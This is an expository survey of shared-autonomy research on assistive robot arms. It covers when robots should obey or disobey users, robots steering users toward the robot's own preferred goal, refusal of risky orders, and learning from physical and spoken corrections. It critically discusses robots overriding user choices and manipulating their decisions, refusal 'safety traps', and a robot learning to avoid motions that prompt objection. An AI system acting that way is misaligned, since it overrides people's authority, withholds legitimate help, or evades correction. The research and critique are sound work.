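The maximum-likelihood robot also chooses the same actions when it misjudges β, the amount of noise in her orders. If the robot's β is half the true value, its estimated weights are half as large, but the ranking of the actions does not change. The optimal robot's actions can change, because β determines how heavily it weighs her orders against its prior beliefs. The maximum-likelihood robot's tolerance of errors in β seems useful for assistive arms, since few researchers have measured β for people with motor impairments. However,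 this tolerance applies only to the choice of action, so an arm that sets its share of control by its confidence will still take too much control if its β is too low.

### An order the robot can never follow

Even a maximum-likelihood robot disobeys the first order if no preferences in its model make that order the best action. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions and two features:

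| Action | Features | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−1, −1) | −(θ₁ + θ₂) |
| Middle | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Last | (1, 1) | θ₁ + θ₂ |

The last action is best if θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, and the first is best if it is negative. If the sum is zero, all three actions tie. The middle action is never better than both of the others, so a robot that acts on its estimate never follows an order to take it, except perhaps to break a tie.

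Suppose the three actions are pouring a little tea, half a mug and a full mug, and the features are the volume and weight of the tea compared with half a mug. The woman orders half a mug because a full one spills when her hand shakes and a little isn't worth lifting. The robot's model assumes that everyone wants either as much tea as possible or as little as possible, so the robot treats her order as a mistake and pours either a little or a full mug.

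Repeating the order doesn't help. Under the noisily rational model, someone is most likely to order the middle action when she is almost indifferent between all three, and even then she orders it only one time in three. The more often she asks for half a mug, the more strongly the robot concludes that she doesn't care how much tea she gets. Adding a third feature, the distance between the amount of tea and half a mug, would fix this. If she gave that feature a weight of −2 and the others no weight, the rewards for the three actions would be −2, 0 and −2.

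### Missing features and extra features

Milli and colleagues simulated this problem with ten actions, ten features that mattered to the person, and β set to 2. They drew the person's preferences and the features of each action at random, then varied how many features a maximum-likelihood robot took into account.

Robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they would have with the correct model, and their autonomy advantage could become negative. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more, but they still had a positive advantage, which eventually reached the maximum possible.

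Part of the difference is geometric. For a robot that tracks one feature, the ten actions are points on a line, and only the two at the ends can ever be best, so it can follow at most two of the ten possible orders. With ten features drawn at random, each of the ten actions is best for some set of preferences, so the robot could follow the first order, whatever it was.

The advantage of disobeying becomes negative when the robot overrides orders that made sense for reasons outside its model. Suppose it tracks how close it puts the mug to the woman's hand, but not which way the handle points. The nearer spot is worth 2 to her for closeness and −5 for the handle, a total of −3. The farther spot is worth 1 for closeness and 5 for the handle, a total of 6. She orders the farther spot, but the robot has learned that she likes the mug close, so it uses the nearer one. It expects this to leave her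 1 better off, but it leaves her 9 worse off.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers do much better to give a robot's model too many features than too few. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

### Obey first, then check the model

The robot can also look for signs that its model is missing something. Milli and colleagues have it obey every order for an initial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulation. It then checks, for each of those orders, whether a maximum-likelihood robot that had seen only that order would have followed it. If the answer is yes for nearly all of them, the robot starts to act on its own estimate. Otherwise, it keeps obeying.

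If four of the woman's first ten orders were for half a mug of tea, the tea-pouring robot would pass this check on only six. If the required pass rate were 90%, it would keep pouring what she asks for. In the simulation, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The check can't help when there are only two options. If a mug and a bottle differ in any feature the robot tracks, some preferences favour the mug and others the bottle, so any single order can be explained and the robot always passes. The robot can also fail the check just because its user makes many mistakes and so often gives orders that no preferences would explain. It will then always obey her, even though she may be the person with the most to gain from a robot that sometimes disobeys.

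*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a faulty robot that passes the check. Its software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. A robot arm, for example, might label both setting a mug down and dropping it as "release". During the initial period, the person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot predicts her orders without error. Once it acts for itself, it performs the bad action every time.

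Carey also shows how much the guarantee of a non-negative advantage depends on a correct model. In one of his games, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe one is worth 1. The robot has a 10% chance of a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever she orders. This leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. She can't gain more than 2 in any game, so she can't gain on average, whatever orders she gives. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, similar to the hard-wired stop button, that engineers can verify separately.

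*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) replaces the one-off check with a continuous one. The robot estimates both the user's preferences and how noisy her input is. If her input seems unlikely under every set of preferences the robot can represent, the robot infers that the input is very noisy and has little confidence in any interpretation.

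Suppose the woman wants a napkin, which isn't on the robot's list, and five of her ten pushes lean towards the mug and five towards the bottle. If the robot assumes that she pushes the right way 98% of the time, those pushes are extremely improbable whether she wants the mug or the bottle. They are over 300,000 times more probable if they are random with respect to both, so the robot can stop treating them as evidence for either object.

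The robot can't tell from this whether she wants something unlisted or has an unsteady hand. If she wants the napkin, it should probably follow her commands, but if her hand is unsteady, following each command literally could be wrong. Bobu and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, in which the robot mistakes a preference its model lacks for a slightly noisy version of one it includes. They expect this more often with more expressive models, because these can explain almost any single input. That somewhat weakens the case for just adding features.

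### Steering the user towards a better goal

The robot that Milli and colleagues describe disobeys to get the user what she wants. The table-clearing robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* goes further and overrides its user's choice of object when it predicts that she will accept the robot's choice instead.

The prediction uses a model from *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017). The model assumes that people respond only to the last few steps of the interaction. It gives each person an adaptability, the probability that she adopts the robot's goal after seeing that it differs from hers. This ranges from 0, if she never switches, to 1, if she switches immediately. The robot starts with a range of possible values and updates how likely each one is as she pushes with it or against it.

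When a person and a robot carry a table together, the robot has to give way to a stubborn partner because otherwise the table won't move. A joystick-controlled arm does all the moving itself, so a robot rewarded only for the task could ignore the joystick. The researchers therefore added a penalty for disagreement. The robot received a reward of 11 for reaching the goal it rated best and 10 for reaching the other, and it lost 0.32 for each step on which it appeared to be pursuing a different goal from the user's.

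Its preferred goal is worth only 1 more, so the robot can afford about three steps of disagreement. If the user's adaptability is 0.75, she gives way after 1.3 steps on average, which costs 0.43, and steering her is worthwhile. If it is 0.25, she takes four steps on average, which costs 1.28, and the robot does better to comply. (This ignores the discount that the method applies to later rewards.)

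The experiment involved 51 people from the local community, who used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table with a robot arm. Each participant said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the experimenters then made the other one the robot's preferred goal. Each person worked with one version of the robot and did the task three times:

| Robot | Participants | Which bottle it reached |
|---|---|---|
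| Always went to its own preferred bottle | 18 | The robot's, by design |
| Steered adaptable users and complied with stubborn ones | 16 | The robot's for 9 participants on the last attempt, and for 12 at least once |
| Helped with whichever bottle the user chose | 17 | The user's first choice on every attempt for 15 participants |

Only one of the people who switched bottles with the steering robot gave a reason unrelated to its behaviour, so the steering clearly changed what people did. The paper also reports that the steering significantly improved team performance, but performance was measured by the same 11 points for the robot's bottle and 10 for the participant's, so the improvement only shows that people switched.

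Participants trusted the steering robot more than the one that always went its own way (p = 0.010), giving it an average of 3.94 out of 5. Surprise may explain some of the difference. The experimenters warned people using the steering robot or the one that simply helped that it "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but the paper mentions no such warning for people whose robot always went its own way. Trust did not differ significantly between the steering robot and the one that simply helped, but with 16 and 17 people in these groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

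### Is steering a form of deference?

A critic can object that a robot like this manages its user rather than deferring to her. It treats her choice of bottle as an obstacle, estimates how firmly she will hold to it, and complies only when the penalty for resisting her would be too large. That penalty protects her trust in the robot, not her authority to choose. In the experiment, nothing was wrong with the bottles people had picked, yet the robot persuaded more than half of the participants to abandon their choice for a benefit that existed only in its reward function.

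The method may also steer some users more than others because it misinterprets why they stop resisting. If a user stops pushing against the arm because her hand is tired, the robot infers that she is adaptable and becomes more likely to keep moving towards its own goal. The robot overrode even some simulated users who never gave way. They began by moving straight ahead, and by the time the robot detected that they would not adapt, it was so close to its own goal that it carried on.

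Defenders can reply that users sometimes choose a grasp that will slip, or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. Nikolaidis (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, argues that robots with access to a lot of information should take the quality of people's decisions into account and actively guide them. Users can still get their way by persisting, as seven of the 16 participants did on their last attempt.

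This reply is convincing for the slipping grasp, because the user would presumably choose another grasp if she knew what the robot knows. It is much weaker when the designer chose the ranking that defines "better", because the robot then has no information that would change her mind.

The robot could avoid much of the objection by telling the user why it disagrees. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* presents a five-step model in which a robot keeps standing objectives such as the user's safety, interprets her immediate aim, infers her plan, checks the plan against those objectives, and mediates any conflict. To mediate, it can propose an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override her. For example, a guide robot might foresee that a turn that is safe now leads to a crossing its user can't manage, and suggest another route before they reach it. The steering arm, by contrast,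 communicates only by moving. None of the groups in the bottle experiment heard a reason for the robot's preference, so it is unclear whether an explanation would have changed how often people switched or made them mind less.

### Refusing orders that would cause harm

The case for disobedience is strongest when the robot can see a danger that the user can't. Guide dogs, for example, learn to refuse an order to step into the road when a car is coming. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this as a game between a leader, who proposes actions, and a follower, who either carries them out or blocks them. The leader knows which actions reach her goal, but only the follower can tell which of the other actions are harmful. The follower gains 1 point for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 point for blocking a harmless one.

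The follower's best strategy is to block harmful orders and obey all the others. Hornig and Mirsky show that if the leader can reach her goal from the starting point, the pair will reach it, even though the follower gets no reward for doing so. This would let a designer build the safety check without specifying the user's goals.

But they also identify "safety traps", groups of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another such situation. There the follower can keep collecting rewards for blocking harmful orders while the leader never reaches the goal. An arm in such a trap would keep the woman safe but never bring her tea. The game also assumes that the follower never misjudges a danger and that the surroundings don't change.

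Its most limiting assumption for an assistive arm is that an action which reaches the goal is never harmful. Lifting a mug of hot tea could get the woman her drink but also scald her. The robot can't protect her without denying her the drink, unless it finds a safer way to get it to her.

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a benchmark to test when and how a robot should refuse an order. In their simulation, a person gives orders whose risk the robot can estimate only roughly. The robot can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with an explanation, with an expression of concern, or with an offer of something safer. Asking for clarification halves the noise in the robot's estimate.

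To model people's reactions, Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, mostly young and based in Ukraine, to read descriptions of ten risky requests, such as an order to carry a crate above the robot's rated capacity. Participants rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 out of 7 when it complied, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative. They also judged refusing with an alternative to be the safest response. The study did not include a plain refusal, so we can't tell how much the wording affected these ratings.

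They then trained four robots in the simulation and tested them with simulated users like those from training, and again under stress, with unfamiliar users and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates:

| Robot | Harm rate, familiar / stress | Refusals per episode, familiar / stress | Trust out of 1, familiar / stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.7% / 9.9% | 14.2 / 27.9 | 0.94 / 0.46 |
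| With memory | 1.9% / 11.4% | 16.6 / 25.5 | 0.97 / 0.56 |
| Compliance blocked at high risk | 1.3% / 8.3% | 15.6 / 31.2 | 0.99 / 0.58 |
| Trained with a limit on harm | 1.5% / 8.9% | 16.9 / 30.1 | 0.97 / 0.46 |

The harm rate is the share of risky orders that the robot obeyed and that then caused harm. A robot that obeyed every order scored 70.2%, not 100%, because some of the risky orders caused no harm. According to the paper's abstract, blocking compliance at high risk eliminates unsafe compliance, but a robot that did this still caused harm on 1.3% of risky orders with familiar users and 8.3% under stress. It also refused twice as often under stress.

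Kuzmenko and Shvai treat trust between about 0.6 and 0.8 as balanced. Trust in all four robots ended up outside that range. By this standard, familiar users trusted all of them too much, and users in the stress test trusted them too little.

The standard robot did less harm when it could ask for clarification and propose an alternative, instead of only obeying or refusing. Without those two options, its harm rate rose from 1.7% to 5.0% with familiar users and from 9.9% to 12.5% under stress. For example, a wheelchair arm could offer to let the tea cool or to fill the mug only halfway, whereas refusing would leave the woman without a drink.

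All the trust figures in the table come from simulated people, and every request in the reading study was clearly dangerous. The participants never saw a robot refuse a safe request, or a risky one whose danger the user understood and accepted. The woman who drinks hot tea every morning would be giving the arm an order of the second kind.

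## What does a robot learn from being corrected?

Even when a robot arm should obey its user's order, it may carry it out in a way she dislikes. Suppose the wheelchair arm is moving a cup across the table at a height of half a metre, and the user wants the cup lower in case it slips. She presses on the arm, and it moves down with her push. When she lets go, the arm can return to its old height or keep the cup low for the rest of the way.

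### Yielding to a push and learning from it

Robots most commonly respond to contact with impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring held it to its planned path. If a person pushes down on an arm that is carrying a cup across a table, the arm moves back up when they let go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy et al., 2021) describes two alternatives, in which the robot either resists the push or goes limp so that the person can guide it. In all three cases the robot returns to its original plan afterwards, so the person would have to hold the arm down all the way across the table to keep the cup low.

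This robot defers to her command while she is pushing it, but not to her goal, which includes how she wants the cup carried. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argue in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong. A push is therefore evidence about what the person wants, and the robot should use it to change how it does the rest of the task. Most shared-autonomy methods infer only which object the user wants, but this one infers how she wants the robot to move.

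A robot could also bend the rest of its path in the direction of the push without learning why she pushed. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where the user wanted a cup of coffee kept away from a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections, and the path-bending robot needed more. A learned preference also applies to parts of the task where the user never pushed. If the woman has pushed the arm closer to one table, it will also stay closer to the next one.

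### From a push to a new cost weight

Like the robot that Milli and colleagues analysed, this one scores its options by weighted features, such as the cup's height or tilt, but the weights measure cost instead of reward. When the woman pushes, the robot updates its weights in four steps:

1. It estimates the path she intended. Her push moves the arm at one point, and the robot spreads that displacement smoothly over the neighbouring points while keeping the start and end of the path fixed.
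2. It measures the features of this corrected path and of the path it had planned.
3. It shifts the weights so that the corrected path costs less relative to the planned one.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it, again under impedance control.

For cost weights, the third step is

new weight = old weight − step size × (feature on corrected path − feature on planned path)

Suppose the push lowers the cup's mean height from 0.5 m to 0.3 m, and the step size is 1. The difference is −0.2, so the cost weight on height rises by 0.2. (Bajcsy and colleagues write the rule with reward weights, which have the opposite sign, so in their version the weight falls by 0.2.)

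The rule is a compromise between two aims. The robot looks for the weight that makes the corrected path as much cheaper than the planned one as possible, but pays a penalty for moving away from its earlier estimate. If the old weight is w₀, it maximises

0.2 × w − (w − w₀)² / 2

and the maximum is at w = w₀ + 0.2. A larger step size makes the penalty smaller, so the robot learns more from each push.

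One push may not be enough. Suppose the arm finds it easiest to carry the cup at 0.5 m, and any other height h adds a cost of (h − 0.5)². With a weight of w on height, the cheapest height is 0.5 − w/2. If the woman always pushes the cup down to 0.3 m, each push halves the remaining error:

| Push | Planned height before | Weight after | Planned height after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 m | 0.20 | 0.40 m |
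| 2 | 0.40 m | 0.30 | 0.35 m |
| 3 | 0.35 m | 0.35 | 0.325 m |

With a step size of 2, the first push would have been enough. With a step size of 5, the same push would have sent the cup down to the table, and she would have had to pull it back up. The designer therefore has to choose between a robot that needs several corrections and one that overreacts.

The robot updates the weights only while the user pushes the arm. If the arm carries the cup at a height she likes and she leaves it alone, the robot doesn't count that as approval. It also keeps a single best estimate of each weight instead of a probability distribution, which makes the update fast enough to run during the task. In a simplified simulation, Losey and colleagues compared this method with a slower one that tracks probabilities. The fast method did slightly worse, scoring 0.62 against 0.55 on a measure of how far the robot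 fell short of the path the user wanted.

Losey and colleagues also chose to plan each new path from the original starting point, although planning from the arm's current position would be quicker. If the arm treated every position she pushed it to as part of its plan, it would never resist her, so she couldn't feel where it was heading or whether it needed another push.

### Did people find the learning robot better?

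Bajcsy and colleagues compared a robot arm that learned from corrections with one that used only impedance control, in a study of ten people with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup in three tasks, each time starting with a wrong objective that made it tilt the cup, carry it too high, or move it over a laptop. The experimenters showed participants the desired path and asked them to make the robot follow it with as little pushing as possible.

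Learning reduced the force people applied, the time they spent pushing, and the robot's deviation from the desired behaviour (all p < 0.0001). Participants also rated the two robots on seven-point scales, on which higher is better:

| | Impedance control only | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how I wanted the task done | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
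| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The learning robot was no easier to anticipate, and one participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". This is a drawback for someone sitting next to the arm, because a push can change its entire remaining path, while the effect of pushing a springy arm is obvious.

The study favoured learning because the robot always started out wrong, which gave participants a reason for nearly every push, and because the robot already knew the one feature that needed changing. A robot that learns from pushes will also learn from an accidental knock, which would have no lasting effect on a robot that only yields. The woman has limited arm movement and may not be able to push a robot arm at all. The update needs only an estimate of the path she intended, so a joystick could in principle supply the correction instead, but the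 study did not test this.

### One push can change several features

It is hard to change only one thing when pushing an arm with seven joints. If the woman presses the cup down by 0.2 and tilts it by 0.1 (with both features on a common scale), the basic rule changes both weights, and the robot learns that she wants the cup both lower and tilted.

Losey and colleagues therefore tested a version that updates only the feature that changed most, here the height. In a simulation with a clumsy user, who tended to pull the cup towards herself while lowering it, the robot needed corrections on an average of 3.56 time steps, compared with 5.24 when it updated every feature at once. When the simulated user pushed perfectly, the two versions behaved identically.

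The results with people were more mixed. Twelve participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high in one task, and both too high and at the wrong angle in another. When both features were wrong, updating one at a time brought the robot closer to the right weights. When only the height was wrong, updating one at a time helped the robot leave the cup's angle alone, but it learned the height less accurately, possibly because some pushes meant to lower the cup mostly tilted it, so the robot updated the wrong weight. Participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned, but they didn't push for less time or with less force.

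Both versions treat each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that this misses how corrections are connected when a task needs several. For example, the woman might lift the cup to clear a vase and then press it down on the other side. A robot that considers the two pushes separately finds that they cancel out and concludes that she has no preference about height, when together they suggest that she wants the cup low except near the vase.

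### Three ways to interpret a correction

Bajcsy and colleagues read a push as a deliberate act that reveals what the person wants. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, note that most earlier work treats a correction either as a new demonstration or as a preference for the corrected path over the original. The choice matters because each reading relies on a different assumption about the person:

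| A correction is | What the robot learns when she lowers the cup to 0.3 m | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A partial demonstration | A good path carries the cup at about 0.3 m | The corrected part is close to what she wants |
| A preference between two paths | 0.3 m is better than 0.5 m | She made the path better, though perhaps not ideal |
| Evidence about her intent | She wants height to count for more | The robot has a sound model of why and how she pushes |

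If the woman wanted the cup at 0.1 m but lacked the strength to push it that far, the robot would learn the wrong height by reading her push as a demonstration, but not by reading it as a preference, since 0.3 m is still better than 0.5 m. But a preference contains less information. Any positive penalty weight on height would explain it, so the robot would need more comparisons, or a prior belief, to work out how low she wanted the cup. Reading the push as evidence about her intent could account for her weakness, but only if the robot's model of her included it.

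In Mehta and Losey's method, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the robot assumes only that the corrected segment is better than small variations of it. Comparing the segment with these variations gives the robot more to learn from than a single comparison with its old path.

Different interpretations of a push can lead to the same update rule. Bajcsy and colleagues show that their rule matches an existing method for learning from demonstrations if the robot treats the corrected path as a new demonstration. It also matches coactive learning, a method that learns from small improvements, if the robot treats the corrected path as its own path with one point moved. So two designers could build the same robot while disagreeing about what a push means, but the disagreement would matter once they changed the rule to allow for weak or clumsy pushes.

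A robot can also learn from a combination of full demonstrations, corrections and preferences. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that earlier combined methods either needed prior information about the tasks the person might want done or had to find the best path by reinforcement learning (trial and error). Both are awkward while someone is holding the arm. Combining sources could be especially useful to the woman, who might manage only a few short corrections but could easily choose between two proposed paths by pressing a button once.

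### Corrections the robot can't represent

Every version of the update assumes that the correction concerns a feature the robot tracks. Suppose the robot tracks height but not tilt, and the woman twists the cup upright, which happens to lower the arm by a few centimetres. The robot can only attribute the correction to height, so it penalizes height more and carries the cup lower, still tilted. She twists it again, and the robot lowers it further. When Bobu and colleagues tested this on a robot arm, the path wobbled as the robot learned and unlearned a preference that the person didn't have.

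Their remedy, which an earlier section introduced through the unlisted napkin, is situational confidence, an estimate of how well the robot's features can explain a correction. For a physical push, the robot estimates it from efficiency. It works out the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount, and compares that with the push it felt:

confidence ∝ 1 / (size of actual push² − size of smallest sufficient push²)

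If the woman wants the cup lower, she pushes almost straight down, perhaps with 5.1 units of force where 5 would have been enough. The squares of these forces differ by about 1. If she twists the cup upright instead, she might apply 5 units but lower the arm only as much as a downward push of 1 unit would have. The squares now differ by 24, so the robot's confidence that it understands her is about 24 times lower.

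The robot converts this confidence into a probability that the correction is about something it tracks, then scales the update by roughly that probability. In the cup example, a probability of 100% raises the weight on height by the full 0.2, 10% raises it by 0.02, and zero leaves it unchanged.

To calibrate the conversion, Bobu and colleagues recorded single corrections from 12 people who were told which feature to correct. The robot's confidence was significantly higher when it tracked that feature (p = 0.0017). Another 12 people then corrected a cup's height or angle in real time. When the robot didn't track the relevant feature, scaling the update brought its behaviour significantly closer to what the person wanted than always learning at full strength did (p = 0.001). The two methods performed about equally well when the robot tracked the feature.

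The participants noticed less unwanted learning (p = 0.0046), but they didn't think the robot completed or understood the task better. This is to be expected, because scaling the update prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson but can't teach it about tilt, so the cup stays tilted.

Efficiency is also an imperfect test. In one experiment on full demonstrations, 12 people moved a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, a feature the robot didn't track. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which it did track, so the robot concluded with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. In another, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's formula favoured dropping to table height at once and staying there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so their sensible paths looked like noise to the robot. It identified the preference clearly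 only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

### Should the arm ignore a correction it doesn't understand?

Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task, but that a robot working on a shared task should stop and ask. It isn't obvious why the assistive robot should be the one to carry on. A correction that fits none of the features the robot considers may be the user's only way to tell it about something its designers left out, such as the tilt of a cup of hot tea.

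The suggestion is more defensible if it applies only to learning. A robot can use a push both to decide where to move now and to learn what to prefer later, and it can do the first without the second. It would let her hold the cup upright for as long as she liked, but leave its weights unchanged and perhaps ask what was wrong. This fits the advice from Milli and colleagues that a robot should err towards obedience while its model is unreliable. If the robot ignored the push entirely, it would be treating her as mistaken when it had the least evidence that she was.

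As in the napkin example, the robot can't tell whether a push is inefficient because its model is missing a feature or because the person's hand is unsteady. If the woman has a tremor, the robot would learn less from her than from someone with a steady hand who wanted the same thing. Calibrating the method on the user's own corrections would probably help.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

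The methods so far use where and how a person pushes, but not when. If the arm moves past the mug towards the bottle and the woman intervenes just as it passes the mug, her timing suggests that she wanted the mug. Wang and colleagues tested whether a robot can use this timing.

The data came from an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which 120 people each supervised a robot arm for about an hour. For each person, the arm tried 64 times to put a block into the hole of matching shape and colour. Sometimes it aimed at the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and participants could take hold of the gripper and guide it whenever they liked. The experimenters told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that successful attempts would earn them a bonus. In fact, the robot followed paths fixed in advance, and everyone received the full bonus. The data cover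 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

Wang and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would intervene. It used seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly the arm was heading for the goal, how smoothly it moved, and how clearly its path revealed where it was going. They compared it with a network that used only the path's efficiency, as a noisily rational model would suggest. The seven-feature network predicted interventions better, which suggests that people respond to more than inefficiency.

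No single feature accounted for the improvement. Removing path efficiency, or how directly the arm was heading for the goal, made predictions somewhat worse at some stages of the movement. Removing distance to the goal made them better, so people seem to judge an arm more by how it is moving than by its distance from the goal.

The researchers then compared three models for inferring the hole that a person had in mind:

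- The timing model asks, for each possible location of the goal, how likely the person would have been to intervene at that moment.
- The position model uses where the person took hold of the gripper and the direction in which they first moved it. From these, it predicts where they will let go, and from that the goal.
- The combined model multiplies the two probabilities, after raising the first to the power 0.8 and the second to the power 0.2 so that timing counts for more.

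Suppose the woman had a 30% chance of intervening at this moment if she wanted the mug and a 10% chance if she wanted a napkin, while her first movement favours the napkin by 2 to 1. The timing favours the mug by 3^0.8, or 2.4 to 1, and her first movement reduces this by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15. The combined odds are 2.1 to 1 for the mug, so the robot gives it a probability of 68%.

Timing helped only in some conditions:

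| Corrections included | Inferring the goal from the start of the correction | Inferring it from the end |
|---|---|---|
| Those made in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path | Combined model beat both others | Combined model did not beat position |
| All, including the latest | Position model beat combined | Combined model did not beat position |

People usually let go of the gripper very close to the right hole, so by the end of a correction the robot had little left to infer. Many people waited until the end of the movement to intervene, when the gripper was often already near the goal, which also left little to infer. Timing was least useful for these late corrections.

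The early result is more valuable for an assistive arm because if the robot can infer the woman's goal as soon as she starts to correct it, she may not have to complete a tiring movement. But Wang and colleagues analysed the recordings afterwards and have not yet used the method on a robot that responds. They also chose the power of 0.8 because it gave the best results on corrections from the first 80% of the path, so the method's advantage on those corrections may be slightly overstated.

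When a person intervenes also depends on things other than the goal. In their earlier analysis of the experiment, the researchers found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. The woman may also need a second or two to switch modes or get her hand to the joystick. A robot that had learned the timing of corrections from people who could grab the gripper at once would wrongly attribute her correction to something the arm did after she had already decided to stop it.

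### Correcting the robot in words

With speech, the user doesn't have to push the arm, and it's often clear which feature they want to change. If the woman says "lower", the robot can raise the weight on height and leave the weight on tilt alone. But the word doesn't specify how much lower, whereas a push from 0.5 m to 0.3 m does. Combining the two kinds of correction could therefore work well, with the user choosing the feature by speech and setting the amount with a small joystick movement.

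Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023) also combined language with shared autonomy in *No, to the Right*. The user steers a robot arm with a simple controller, and a learned model maps her inputs to motions based on what she has asked for. A further phrase, such as the one in the title, changes that mapping during the task. People completed more tasks with this system than with one that carried out instructions autonomously or one that accepted only a single instruction at the start. The user still steers the arm after a correction, so the robot continues to defer to her commands after it has interpreted her words.

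Vision-language-action models, such as the network in Assistron, seem well suited to spoken corrections because they already take language as input. But they don't respond immediately. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, tested networks that predict 16 actions at a time and carry out 8 of them before taking new input. At their basic speed of ten actions a second, a correction that arrived just after the network had taken its input would have no effect for 0.8 seconds. An arm moving at 10 cm per second would travel 8 cm in that time, in addition to the distance it covered while the user was speaking. That delay may be acceptable for "a bit lower" but not for "stop", which needs an input that bypasses the network.

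A network may also interpret a correction correctly but lack the skill to carry it out. Assistron's network completed few of its sub-tasks from spoken instructions alone, and more of them would probably have helped less than the joystick did.

### Learning from interventions without a list of features

The cup-carrying robots learn weights on features that a designer chose. A robot can instead change its policy directly, by treating each intervention as an example of what to do in that situation. This avoids relying on a list of features that might omit tilt. But it also loses the main benefit of learning weights, which is that one push can change how the robot behaves elsewhere.

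A robot can also learn from a person's decision to intervene. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Spencer and colleagues that treats the moment of intervention as a boundary between behaviour the person will tolerate and behaviour she won't. The robot can therefore learn something even while the woman does nothing, because her inaction suggests that the motion is acceptable so far. The weight update described above doesn't use that evidence. However, the inference is unreliable if she does nothing because she is tired or can't reach the joystick in time.

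Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) go further by predicting when a person will intervene and what correction she will make, and using both predictions to train the policy. Wang and colleagues report that this improved the robot's policy, but object that nobody checked whether the model matches how people decide to intervene. The model assumes that users are noisily rational, and a model of that kind predicted the timing of interventions less well in Wang and colleagues' data. A wrong model could still train a policy that is useful on average while misinterpreting a particular user.

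Wang and colleagues hope that predicting interventions will help designers plan motions that avoid unnecessary corrections or prompt informative ones. But as with the earlier worry, a robot rewarded for finishing uninterrupted could learn to stop just short of motions that would make the woman object. Prediction seems safer if the robot's reward doesn't depend on how often she intervenes.

Designers can fix some errors without the user's correction. Xu and colleagues found that their networks sometimes handed over a tool before the person had reached for it. In the training recordings, a sequence of actions could begin while the robot was still waiting and end after the handover had started, so the network learned to move too soon. They fixed this by steering the network's output while it ran, without retraining it. In a study with 16 people who assembled a radio with the robot, the steered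 version worked faster and failed less often than one that simply looked again more often. This kind of fix works from the first attempt, and the user doesn't have to do anything, but designers can use it only for faults they have already found. The robot can learn the woman's preference for a low cup only from her, and Bajcsy and colleagues leave open when it should apply such a lesson to a new task.

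## What changes when a robot assists the same person for days or months?

A robot that works with one person for months can learn far more about her than one she uses for an afternoon. Suppose the woman likes her cup carried low, and on every trip across the table she pushes down on her wheelchair's robot arm three times, for two seconds each. If the arm doesn't retain these corrections between trips, ten trips a day add up to a minute of pushing, or half an hour a month. But what the robot has learned can also go out of date.

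### Is repeated correction a sign of success or failure?

If the woman is still making the same correction after a month, the arm has given way to each push without deferring to the goal behind it. Frequent correction can look like proper deference because she can still overrule the arm, but each correction takes effort, and she may have little to spare. On this view, corrections should become rarer, much as the optimal robot in Milli and colleagues' model obeys less often once it has learned to catch its user's mistakes.

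The opposite worry is that a robot that no longer expects correction will keep serving a goal its user has dropped. If she has had coffee every morning for a month and then gives it up, what the arm has learned about her mornings will lead it to the wrong drink. Counting corrections won't show which view is right in a particular case, because the number falls both when the robot learns what she wants and when she gives up on correcting it.

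### Noticing a goal that isn't on the list

A robot with a fixed list of goals can't learn to help with anything else. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues point out in the 2021 workshop paper *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* that the hundredth attempt at an unlisted task is as hard for the user as the first. In their alternative, lifelong shared autonomy, the robot detects when none of its known goals explains the user's inputs, gives her control, and learns the new goal from what she does.

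As the unlisted napkin showed, the goal belief can't reveal a missing goal. So Zurek and colleagues apply situational confidence to each goal separately, measuring how well it explains the user's steering:

confidence in a goal = (time steps × dimensions of movement) / (2 × detour)

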